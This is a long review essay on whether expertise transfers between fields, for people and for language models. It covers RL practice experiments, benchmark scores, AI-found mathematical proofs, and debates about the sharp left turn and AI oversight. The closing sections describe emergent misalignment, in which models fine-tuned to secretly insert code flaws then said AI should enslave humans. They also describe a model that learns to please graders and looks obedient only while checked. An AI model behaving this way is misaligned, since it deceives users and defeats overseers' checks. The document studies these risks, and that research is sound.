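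Maniparambil and colleagues link the improvement to habits that puzzles and mathematics share. The original model hardly ever proposed a tentative idea or abandoned a line of reasoning, but it learned to do both by imitating puzzle solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning then made these habits 70 to 80 percent less frequent, apparently because a model that has become good at puzzles rarely needs to backtrack. The bonus reversed much of this decline.

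This can explain only part of the result. The version trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the ordinary version did not, and only three of its 24 successful attempts at them showed the patterns of turning back that the researchers had identified. The difference between 29 and 36 percent is also uncertain because it comes from 100 problems and one original model. The puzzle solutions came from a DeepSeek reasoning model whose training had included mathematics, so the model trained on them may have copied habits that the DeepSeek model had learned from mathematics.

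### Stored skill or new transfer

Unlike a chess master who has never studied medicine, the models had already been trained on mathematics, science and medicine in pretraining, before they were given practice problems. A closer human comparison would be someone who has read the textbooks in every subject without doing any exercises, then spends a month solving mathematics problems. If she does better in physics afterwards, she may only have learned to use what she had read. Maniparambil and colleagues interpret their result this way, as better searching and checking with mathematical knowledge that the model already had.

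A model can also stop showing a skill it has stored, then show it again after more training. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. At first, it recognised 27 percent of true theorems as true. After it was trained to imitate counterexamples, it recognised none and invented counterexamples to them instead. Reinforcement learning then raised the share it recognised to about 65 percent, although every statement in both stages of training was false.

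The model had not seen a true theorem labelled as true in either stage of training, so it probably had much of its ability to recognise them from the start. When the researchers asked directly whether each theorem was true or false, even the model trained only by imitation got 21 percent right. The reward mattered too, since a version that also earned partial credit for incomplete counterexamples recognised only 34 percent of true theorems with the original wording.

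To distinguish new transfer from skills stored during pretraining, researchers need to control the pretraining data. They could train several models from scratch on the same material, varying only the amount from a second field, with none for at least one model. All the models would then practise only the first field and take a test in the second, with a few examples to show them how to answer. If a model with no earlier exposure to the second field improved on the test, practice would have produced new transfer. If only the models with earlier exposure improved, practice would mainly have brought out or built on skills they already had.

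In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) ran an experiment similar to this one. They trained models with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of invented arithmetic problems. The same calculations appeared in different settings, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The pretraining data included problems of up to 20 steps in one setting but only two-step problems in the other, and the researchers varied the number of these two-step problems. They then trained the models on both settings with reinforcement learning.

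When the second setting made up none or 0.1 percent of the pretraining material, the models didn't learn it through practice, even though half the practice problems used it. Reinforcement learning has little to reward if almost every attempt fails. When the share was 1 percent, the models learned to solve even the 20-step problems. That share was still about 100 million tokens, but it contained only the simplest kind of material, so practice added far more skill than pretraining had supplied.

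Zhang and colleagues also pretrained models on problems of up to ten steps, then gave them practice on problems of 11 to 14 steps. This raised the share of 15- to 20-step problems that a model could solve within 128 attempts. Practice can therefore combine stored parts into abilities that a model lacked before, much as skill generalization combines what several experts know. Practice on problems that a model could already solve only made correct answers more frequent.

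These two settings use identical arithmetic, so they are much closer than cardiology and contract law. The models also practised both, so the experiment does not show whether practising only one would have helped with the other. It does show how much the benefit of practice can depend on coverage, and it fits Yang and colleagues' suspicion about why models improve so easily at mathematics.

### More kinds of practice

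Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, wrote 400 programs to give models more varied practice. Each program generates and checks one kind of problem, such as sorting numbers, solving a sudoku or finding an integral. They trained each of four models separately on 1, 4, 16 and 256 kinds, kept the other settings the same, and tested them on 50 other kinds. All four models did better on the new kinds when they had practised more kinds. Since each program can generate unlimited problems, a model that practised only one kind lacked variety but never ran out of problems.

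Zeng and colleagues then took a model that had almost stopped improving and trained it on all 400 kinds. Its average on six outside tests of mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.4 percentage points. Continuing its original training instead added only 0.5 points, even with more than three times the computation.

Other results point the same way, with gains of varying size:

- In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), 20,000 invented programming problems of four kinds improved mathematics more than 25,000 real competition problems did.
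- In *Forge* (2026), training on ten kinds of task instead of three, with about the same total amount of data, raised the average score on unfamiliar tests only from 53.0 to 53.6.
- *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that adding tasks does almost nothing when a model practises in only a few simulated environments.

Variety might teach a model general habits, such as checking its work. It might also make a new problem more likely to resemble one the model has practised. With 256 kinds drawn at random from the same collection as the test, many of the 50 new kinds probably had a close relative in training. Improvement on those kinds would be near transfer, which also occurs in people. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could remove the close relatives of each test problem from training and see how much of the benefit remains.

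## General-purpose models in professional work and research mathematics

The leading commercial models are not limited to what a person can study in a lifetime, so their results by late 2026 give some idea of how broad a learner can become without that limit. They do skilled work in many fields, though unevenly. Since May 2026 they have also solved famous mathematical problems, at least one by combining distant fields.

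### Paid work in many fields

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects that professionals had been paid to do. An agent succeeds if evaluators judge its work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. By November 2026, the figure was 41.3 percent, for Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2.

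A single person would probably do badly on such a test. If the projects came equally from 20 fields, a freelancer who always matched the professionals in two fields and never in the others would score 10 percent. But an average doesn't show how much success varies between fields. A model could reach 41.3 percent by succeeding on about two projects in five in every field, or on nearly all projects in some fields and none in others.

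Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives scores for several models on a range of other tests:

| Score (%) | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE) | 56.3 | 69.9 | 62.3 | 65.5 |
| Scientific research (Terminal-Bench-Science) | 52.6 | 74.6 | 58.7 | 68.1 |
| Business workflows (AutomationBench) | 31.4 | 51.4 | 42.5 | 41.4 |
| Knowledge work (AA-Briefcase) | 61.5 | 66.1 | 61.2 | 52.0 |
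| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9 | 41.3 | 21.3 | 20.8 |
| Hard questions from many academic subjects (Humanity's Last Exam) | 65.6 | 74.2 | 67.7 | 57.2 |
| Simulated robotics (RoboDojo) | 27.6 | 64.9 | 39.4 | 29.8 |

The tests differ in difficulty, so a higher score in science than in business does not mean that a model is better at science. Comparing models with each other is more useful. Fable 5.2 leads in every row, although Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which is not in the table, scored 53.9 percent on business workflows. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beats Anthropic's Opus 5.5 in software engineering and science but trails it by about nine points in knowledge work and ten on the academic questions. Like two professionals, two models of similar overall ability can therefore have quite different strengths.

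Progress is also uneven. Between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, the robotics score rose by 37 points and the knowledge-work score by less than five. All seven scores went up, which may reflect a gain in general ability or separate gains in each field, since developers train a new model in many fields at once.

Some gaps are deliberate. Anthropic sends many questions about biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, because people could use Fable 5.2's abilities in those fields to build weapons or attack computer systems. A user may therefore think Fable 5.2 is weaker in biology than it is.

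### A general model against a specialist

Developers can also give a general model extra training in one field. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI tested how much this helps. It created o1-ioi by giving o1, a general model trained by reinforcement learning, further training in programming. o1-ioi also used a hand-designed selection method. For each part of a problem in a programming olympiad, it wrote 10,000 programs, grouped those that gave the same outputs, and chose up to 50 to submit. OpenAI compared o1-ioi with o3, a later general model without this method, in simulated contests from the website Codeforces.

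| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among human contestants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (no reasoning training) | 808 | 11th |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra practice only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, with the selection method | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

Specialisation helped o1. The extra practice raised its Codeforces rating by 134 points, and the selection method added another 407. But o3 beat the specialised system, o1-ioi, by 510 points. On the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with 50 submissions allowed per problem, o3 scored 396 points and o1-ioi scored 213. A gold medal took about 360. During training, o3 had also learned to check its own work, often by writing a simple, slow program and comparing that program's answers with those of its faster one.

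OpenAI gave o3 much more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, so the result does not show that breadth made o3 a better programmer. A version of o3 with extra programming practice might have done better still. In practice, though, a specialised version of one model can soon fall behind the general version of the next.

This may happen more slowly in medicine or law, where a program cannot check most of the answers. Newer comparisons are hard to interpret. On one cybersecurity test, Anthropic lists 67.6 percent for the general Opus 5.5 and 61 percent for OpenAI's specialized GPT-6 Cyber, but the two companies' models did different tasks.

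### Undiscovered public knowledge

In the 1980s, the information scientist Don Swanson pointed out that a discovery can be hidden in published work. If some papers show that A affects B, and others show that B affects C, then A may affect C even if nobody has connected the two findings. Swanson called this *undiscovered public knowledge*. It is most likely where two groups of researchers do not cite each other.

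Swanson's best-known example was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold or stress cuts off blood flow to the fingers and toes. One group of papers linked the condition to thick, slow-flowing blood. Another group reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later study of patients supported the idea. He needed only to read both groups of papers and see that they were connected, without doing an experiment of his own.

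Language models have been trained on both groups of papers in almost every such case, so the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a guest why they had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorised as much would notice when two facts about the same symptom pointed to a cure. Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025) reprints the question with a reply from the economist Tyler Cowen. In 2023 Cowen had joked that models probably had made such connections and people just hadn't asked for them, but by 2025 he was less sure. Patel said nobody had given him a good answer.

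The two-expert experiments suggest part of an answer, since models often fail to combine two facts unless they write out the step between them. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *LLM Daydreaming*, offers two more reasons. A model's parameters normally stop changing after training, so it cannot build on its own ideas over the years as a researcher does. A model also does nothing until prompted, whereas people's minds keep working in the background and sometimes produce ideas about things they weren't consciously considering.

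Gwern proposes a "daydreaming" program to make up for this. It would pick two facts at random, have one model look for a connection, and have another judge whether the result was interesting. It would add good ideas to the store of facts, to be combined with others. The search would be expensive because a million facts form about 500 billion pairs, almost all of them useless. Gwern guesses that it might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to run, and few users would pay that much for an occasional insight.

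Cowen's joke implies that asking a model a good question should be enough to get a discovery, while Gwern's essay implies that it should rarely help, because a model has to keep learning in order to discover anything. Mathematics is a convenient place to test these predictions, since mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems and can tell whether a proof is right.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give *n* − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found that a grid does better if one unit is not the distance between neighbouring points but a longer distance that occurs in many directions. For example, 1,105 is the sum of two squares in four ways:

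1,105 = 4² + 33² = 9² + 32² = 12² + 31² = 23² + 24²

On a square grid, a point 4 steps across and 33 steps up is √1,105 steps away, by Pythagoras's theorem. The pairs 9 and 32, 12 and 31, and 23 and 24 give the same distance. Each of the four pairs gives eight points, because the two numbers can swap places and each can go in either direction. If √1,105 steps count as one unit, every point far from the edge of the grid therefore has 32 partners at unit distance. There are this many because 1,105 is 5 × 13 × 17, and each extra prime of the right kind doubles the number of partners, from 8 with 5 alone to 16 with 5 × 13 and 32 with all three.

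But each extra prime also makes the distance longer, so the grid has to be much larger. As a result, the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and for nearly 80 years most experts believed him.

In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved his conjecture by constructing arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014, according to OpenAI (2026). With that exponent, 10^100 times as many points would give each point about 25 times as many partners. The gain is small in practice, but it keeps growing in a way the conjecture ruled out.

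The proof begins, like Erdős's, by treating each point of the grid as a number. The point *a* steps across and *b* steps up becomes *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Algebraic number theory studies this number system and far more complicated ones, whose size is called their *degree*. Erdős used more and more primes in one system, while the model kept the primes fixed and used systems of higher and higher degree.

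This helps if each increase in degree multiplies the number of points by no more than some fixed amount *C*, and the number of partners per point by at least some fixed amount *c*. At degree *d*, there are then *n* = *C*^*d* points, and each has

*c*^*d* = *n*^(log *c* ÷ log *C*) partners.

If, for illustration, *C* were a million and *c* were 2, the exponent would be 0.05. The difficulty is finding systems in which *C* does not grow with the degree. The model found them in *infinite class field towers*, endless sequences of number systems whose members do not become too thinly spread as the degree rises. Algebraic number theorists knew these towers well and had used them to design codes and pack spheres, but they were surprised that the towers mattered for distances on a flat surface.

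### Who could have found it

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) checks and simplifies the proof. The nine mathematicians also discuss how the proof came about, and their comments show how unevenly the necessary knowledge was spread. Noga Alon believes every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Timothy Gowers had thought about it a little but says he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood know the number theory but had never heard of the problem.

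Thomas Bloom lists what a person would have needed in order to find the proof. A good mathematician had to:

- spend a lot of time on the problem;
- seriously try to disprove the conjecture, although Erdős believed it;
- think it worth a great deal of effort to try other number systems; and
- know enough about class field towers to see that existing results would complete the argument.

Only the last of these is mainly about breadth, while the others are about where people put their time. At least one person with the right background did try. Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist, briefly looked for a counterexample using number systems of limited degree. He also thought of letting the degree grow, but such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail, and he made no progress. Sawin explains that a person might reasonably have given up because the most natural way to extend Erdős's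 method gives the same answer in every number system, so there is no sign that a sequence of larger ones would help.

Wood thinks that a group with the nine mathematicians' expertise would have found a counterexample if it had spent as much time looking for one as the nine spent on the model's proof. In Jones's model of inventors, people can always form the team that an idea needs. Here nobody formed the team because nobody knew that the problem needed number theorists. An AI model that already knows both fields does not have to know this in advance. Within weeks of the connection becoming public, four mathematicians, including Bloom, had used related techniques to disprove a version of another well-known Erdős conjecture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

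Gowers suggests a way to think about how hard a proof is to find. Suppose that an expert could work out the proof in time *t* after getting a hint of *k* bits, which is the same as *k* answers to yes-or-no questions. Without the hint, the expert could try every possible hint in turn, so

difficulty ≈ 2^*k* + *t*

An expert who already knows a relevant result needs no hint to supply it, or at most a suggestion to look it up. Breadth therefore reduces *k*, the number of bits of hints needed, and each bit saved halves the number of hints to try. If a person with the right background needed 10 bits, they would have about a thousand hints to try, while a person without it who needed 20 would have about a million. Persistence also helps, because it lets a learner try more hints.

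Gowers guesses that the unit distance proof needs a fairly short hint. The hint "look for a counterexample" takes one bit, although most people would have found that bit surprising. He thinks models have an advantage on problems like this because they have an encyclopaedic knowledge of mathematics and have time to try unlikely ideas. The model's written reasoning fits this description. According to Shankar, the model spent most of its effort trying to build a counterexample, went quickly through ideas from many areas of mathematics, and became methodical once it reached the crucial one.

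Other attempts show how much persistence matters when a model's knowledge stays the same. In late 2025, two young enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, started giving Erdős problems to the public model GPT-5.2. Quanta Magazine reports that the model made little progress when they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to make problems sound easier than they were.

*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many AI agents work together on one problem. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, the system arrived at the central design of OpenAI's proof over 15 rounds of exploration, with each round passing its partial results, objections and failed attempts to the next. Its developers already knew that the conjecture was false, which may have made the search easier. Even so, it seems that another company's model also had the necessary knowledge, and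 that repeated, organised attempts helped it use that knowledge.

### A problem that specialists had worked on for years

Gowers also expected models to soon solve problems that people would find harder to dismiss as easier than they had seemed. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of errors, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the remaining manuscripts contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science.

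The conjecture concerns systems of equations such as

*x*₁ − *x*₂ = 3 (mod 7)

where "mod 7" means that only the remainder after division by 7 counts. Suppose that someone promises you that 99 percent of the equations in a large system can be true at once. The conjecture is that, if the number in place of 7 is large enough, finding values that make even 1 percent of them true is *NP-hard*. This means that it is at least as hard as thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has a fast general method. If so, for many practical problems in which people look for the best arrangement, the approximate methods already known are about as good as any fast method can be.

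Unlike the unit distance problem, this one had specialists trying to prove the right answer. Dana Moshkovitz had worked on it since about 2009. Her husband, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), describes in *More podcasts, conversations, talks* the lectures she gave after studying the model's proof for several weeks. Earlier attempts relied on two *codes*, ways of writing information with so much repetition that a few spot checks reveal errors. Both codes had limitations that blocked the proof. The model constructed a new code that avoids them. Moshkovitz calls it "Hadamard with a noise test" because it builds on one of the old codes.

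She regards this code as the main innovation. The proof also contains some smaller tricks, including one that uses harmonic numbers, the sums 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. The specialists knew the old codes and where they failed. They lacked the new construction, but they did not obviously need knowledge from a distant field to find it. The model may have got the idea from elsewhere in mathematics, but reasoning skill looks much more important here than in the unit distance proof.

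Lack of attention cannot explain every other case either. In November 2026, a startup called Physical Superintelligence used an internal Claude model to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be at certain tasks. Aaronson, who posed it with Andris Ambainis in 2009, says that some experts and graduate students had built their whole research programmes around it.

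### How much breadth contributed

Patel's question was a good one because models had broad knowledge for years before they made discoveries like these. Newer models probably know more, but their knowledge has grown far less than their record of discoveries. Their reasoning and their ability to work on a problem for a long time have improved much more than their knowledge, so they probably account for most of the increase in discoveries.

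The cost of the successful attempts suggests that the models did not search by trying an enormous number of ideas on each problem. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* estimated that the tokens needed to solve ten problems cost about $2,000 in total, or $200 each. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports an estimate that the October results took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use each. That is enough to explore many ideas, but far too little to find a long hint by random guessing if a proof needs one.

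Models also search across many problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems to get the 372 groups of October results. That is a success rate of about 9 percent. By May, a Google DeepMind agent had solved 9 of 353 Erdős problems, or 2.5 percent, at a few hundred dollars per problem. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof, points out that people usually choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply, whereas models go through entire lists. Published successes therefore make a model look more reliable than it is on any one problem.

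Broad training makes this kind of search possible, even when no proof combines distant fields. The ten August problems came from eight areas, including group theory, quantum complexity and cryptography. A human team would need several specialists to attempt them all, while one model can try each in turn. Its abilities still vary across mathematics. Quanta Magazine notes that most Erdős problems are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, which have proved more accessible to language models than other areas.

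Some results are also out of a person's reach because of their length. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a far-reaching statement about the distribution of prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the computer-checkable version runs to 17.4 million lines. Someone who read one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need more than 16 years to finish. Computer-checked proofs are usually much longer than the arguments behind them, so a person might understand the proof far sooner, but writing out and checking every step by hand would take a large part of a career.

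These results favour Cowen's joke over the idea that a model must keep learning to discover anything. After training, the unit distance model solved its problem with no human help beyond being given the question. But people had chosen the questions, and in mathematics they had spent decades writing them down. Swanson, by contrast, first had to notice that papers on fish oil were relevant to Raynaud's syndrome. Finding a connection that nobody has thought to ask about may still require Gwern's compute-heavy search through pairs of ideas.

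## The argument from human experts to the risks of advanced AI

People who disagree about the risks of AI often agree that an expert in one field is usually ordinary in others. Some infer from this that AI will also have to master fields separately, which would give society time to adjust to each advance. Others think human specialists are a misleading guide to AI, because the same kind of brain can learn either cardiology or rocket design. They expect a machine with that general ability to become capable in many fields at once, perhaps including some that its developers never considered.

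### Expecting progress field by field

In *Training AI will take longer than you think* (2025), a post on his blog Wyclif's Dust, the economist David Hugh-Jones argues that learning to predict text made AI progress look more general than it was, because the internet happens to contain text about almost every field. Doing a job also takes tacit skill, which a model has to learn from practice tasks that are scarce and expensive to make. Nobody knows how much a good lawyer's tacit skills would help a doctor, or how much a Leeds town planner's would help in Bristol. Because human experts spend years specialising, he expects AI to master fields "one by one".

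But people learn fields one by one partly because they can only be in one place at a time. A developer can have copies of a model practise law, medicine and town planning in the same week. If every field needs its own practice, training a model in many fields will be expensive but won't necessarily take long.

The engineer Eric Drexler also expected specialised systems, for a different reason. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he distinguishes learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories would still be an expert. People normally have both abilities, but developers can release an AI system that performs a task without learning anything new. Drexler therefore pictured advanced AI as a collection of services, such as translation, theorem proving and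 aircraft design, including some that develop new services. Together they could do everything expected of a general intelligence, although no single system could.

Drexler's report came out shortly before GPT-2. In *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* (2023), Matthew Barnett argues that Drexler missed the importance of large general models. Training a new model from scratch for each task wastes computation when developers can train one general model and adapt it to each task with little more. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), Drexler writes that he "had no idea" how strong and general language models would become. He still expects specialists to do much of the work, with general models coordinating them.

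He argues partly that small models take much less computation to train. The computation for training grows with the number of parameters times the amount of text, and developers usually increase both together. A model with a tenth of the parameters therefore needs a hundredth of the computation. With the computation needed for one model with 500 billion parameters, a developer could train 100 models with 50 billion each, which would have ten times as many parameters in total. But each small model would train on a tenth as much text as the large one. Few fields have that much text of their own, so much of the specialized models' training text would probably be the same general material.

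Robin Hanson's version emphasises accumulated knowledge. In 2011 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of AI. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how thinking works might let one AI overtake everyone else. He pointed out that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, and that chimpanzees cannot do science. Hanson replied in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the correlation between people's abilities might reflect something as simple as brain chemistry, and that chimpanzees lack enough culture to build on one another's discoveries. He expected future AI to owe its breadth mainly to "vast mental content" and computing power.

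Language models support part of each view. They get much of their ability from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson would expect, but one general training method lets a single network learn from all of it. A commenter in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gave Hanson credit because the most useful systems relied heavily on imitating human experts and mostly did not create new knowledge. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 have made the claim about new knowledge out of date.

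### A general skill at solving problems

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In an online supplement, *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, they point out that people have flown faster than falcons and dived deeper than whales, although our ancestors did neither. They conclude that evolution selected people for a general ability to solve problems.

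Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate what such a skill might be by imagining two women who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere and could help design another town's streets. Yudkowsky and Soares think some kinds of learning are more like Beth's, though they admit that nobody has a mature theory of how this works.

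London taxi drivers are a real version of Beth. Their experience helped them learn an unfamiliar town, but it didn't make them better at reasoning or remembering stories. A map can make someone much more flexible within a field without helping them in others.

Yudkowsky and Soares also mention AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Versions of its algorithm later mastered chess and Atari games. The learning method was general, but a network trained on Go needed new training to play chess, much as a person would. This supports the idea that one kind of learner can master many fields, rather than the idea that skill in one field spreads to the next.

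### What human evolution can show

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares bases his case for risk on evolution. People reached the Moon even though natural selection never tested their ability to build rockets. Selection did favour having children, but people who understood this still used condoms. Soares expects that an AI system will similarly become capable far outside its training at some point, but that its *alignment*, its tendency to pursue the goals its developers intended, will not extend as far. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

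The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). If a brain changes what it has learned twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution adjusts the species' genes once. In most species, all that learning is lost when the animal dies. If people pass on one ten-thousandth of it through culture, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as evolution. Pope thinks this explains the sudden rise of human abilities. AI developers have no comparable loss to recover, because training changes a model's parameters directly and they keep the result.

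Pope also explains human breadth differently, arguing that people became capable in new fields by collecting information about them, which is largely what science does. Pope expects an AI to need new data for a new field too.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Pope's standard is too strict, because we could make few arguments from precedent if we had to ignore every past case whose known cause does not apply directly to AI. Pope's explanation also leaves open the risk of an AI becoming competent in a field its developers had left out. People had no training set about rockets, so they ran the experiments themselves, and an AI that could do the same might also learn a new field. Pope accepts that AI systems gathering their own data could speed up progress suddenly, but he thinks researchers can study the risks in current systems first.

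### The argument in four premises

Together, these ideas suggest an argument that advanced AI is dangerous:

1. People are expert in few fields mainly because their lives are short.
2. AI models do not have this limit.
3. Their competence will therefore be broad.
4. The values that developers intend them to have will not spread as far as their competence.

If all four premises are true, models will be highly capable in some situations where developers cannot rely on them to behave well. Soares argues for the third premise from evolution and does not need the first two, so his argument could hold even if the argument from human experts failed.

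In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt the first premise. They argue that evolution specialised the human brain for survival. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he loses to programs that are fairly easy to write. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had argued that the brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems.

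Carlsen's losses show that the brain limits how well anyone can play chess, but the first premise concerns how many fields a person could master to the standard of other experts. Jones's evidence on inventors suggests that time is the main limit on that number, at least within a normal career. But short lives do not explain why skill in one field fails to transfer to others, so the first premise gives us reason to expect competence only in the fields a model has trained on.

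The second premise is true of reading time, but models also need far more practice than people to learn some skills. Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* (2025) notes that a teenager learns to drive in less than 100 hours, while Waymo's self-driving cars have logged millions. That is at least 10,000 times as much. If every field required that much practice, models could stay narrow for lack of it, even if they had time to read everything.

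Copying makes up for much of the difference because, as Drexler points out, AI systems can pool the experience of many copies. If 3,000 cars each drive for ten hours a day, together they collect a million hours of driving in about a month. Pooling works well in programming, where copies can easily practise in parallel, but less well in surgery, where each attempt needs a patient or a good simulation. The second premise is therefore stronger for some fields than for others.

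Even with unlimited practice time, models could stay narrow because of gaps in their training material. In *Large language models are general but not that general*, Andrew Ng attributes the breadth of language models to the range of topics on the public web. He adds that they still struggle to adopt some writing styles that many human editors could adopt. Goldfeder and colleagues raise a theoretical objection based on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem. But the theorem covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern to learn. Cardiology, law and engineering share language, arithmetic and much else, so the theorem is little help in judging whether one model can learn all three.

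A model can be dangerous without being good at everything. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* allows that an AI with general scientific ability might lack skill in physics, as many clever people do. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), an essay published by MIRI, argues that having all the sciences together is much more powerful than the sum of what each can do alone. The unit distance proof, which brought together distant parts of mathematics, is a small example of combining fields. By late 2026 the leading models did skilled work in many fields, so the third premise no longer depends on an inference from human experts.

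Soares and Pope disagree most about the fourth premise. Pope expects alignment to carry over fairly well, because training a model to act in a certain way mainly makes it act similarly in similar situations. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven technical advances, and expects none of the advances to make any of the techniques useless. This comparison is a useful check on whether alignment survives changes in how developers build models, but it is weaker evidence about whether alignment survives when a model starts working in an unfamiliar field.

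Soares is pessimistic mainly because he thinks many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, but nothing similar pushes a model toward the goals people want. For example, if an AI reasons badly about bridges, its bridges will fall down, and it can learn from this even if no developer is watching. But if it has the wrong goal for a bridge, the bridge can still stand, and the AI may get no such correction.

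Steven Byrnes restates the dispute in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Optimists argue that if an AI is robustly motivated to be obedient, that motivation can guide it in a wide range of situations. Pessimists ask whether training has produced that motivation. A model that had learned to please its graders, for instance, would look just as obedient while they were checking. Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much people will supervise AI systems and how much the systems will do on their own.

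### How the source of breadth affects oversight

Under this argument, the danger comes from fields in which a model has skill but does not behave well, not from broad competence itself. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 fields and developers train a model in 60 of them.

| What happens | Fields with skill | Fields with good conduct | Fields with skill but not good conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
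| No transfer, with examples of good conduct in all 60 fields | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| No transfer, with examples of good conduct in only 40 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Skill spreads to 30 more fields, good conduct to none | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| Skill and good conduct both spread to the same 30 | 90 | 90 | 0 |

If a model's breadth comes from the range of fields in its training material, developers have several ways to oversee it. They can check that material to see where the model is likely to be skilled. They can add examples of good conduct from the same fields, such as a chemist refusing to help make a poison. They can remove material about a dangerous field. Drexler suggests limiting what a coordinating model knows and giving it selective access to outside specialists.

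Developers can't read all of the trillions of tokens they train a model on, so it may learn about fields they never meant to include. Even if a model behaves well in each of two fields, it may not behave well when it combines them. Drexler warns of this in systems made of many specialised models, where a coordinating model could direct enormous resources even if it had few abilities of its own.

If a model's breadth comes from transfer, a list of its training material will not show everything it can do. Developers would have to think of fields it never trained on and test it in them. They could not provide examples of good conduct for a field they had overlooked, so they would depend on good conduct transferring there too.

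The experiments on mathematics practice mostly suggest that skill in a field depends on training data that covers it, because gains outside mathematics seem to depend heavily on what pretraining included. An AI that gathers its own data would still need that coverage, but its developers would no longer choose the fields. They could record what the AI studied, but they might not read the record until it had already become skilled.

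### When bad behaviour spreads from code

Some of the best evidence on whether values spread from one field to others comes from an experiment in which harmful values spread. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with undisclosed security flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the resulting model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, including saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

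The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Neither produced the same broad misbehaviour, so the flawed code was not enough by itself to cause it, and it mattered that the assistant seemed to be deceiving the user.

Betley's colleague Owain Evans reported in a 2025 talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1. It also appeared in reasoning models and in base models, which have been pretrained but not trained to be assistants. Soligo (2025), working with models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, asked why a model would become generally misaligned when it could just learn to write bad code.

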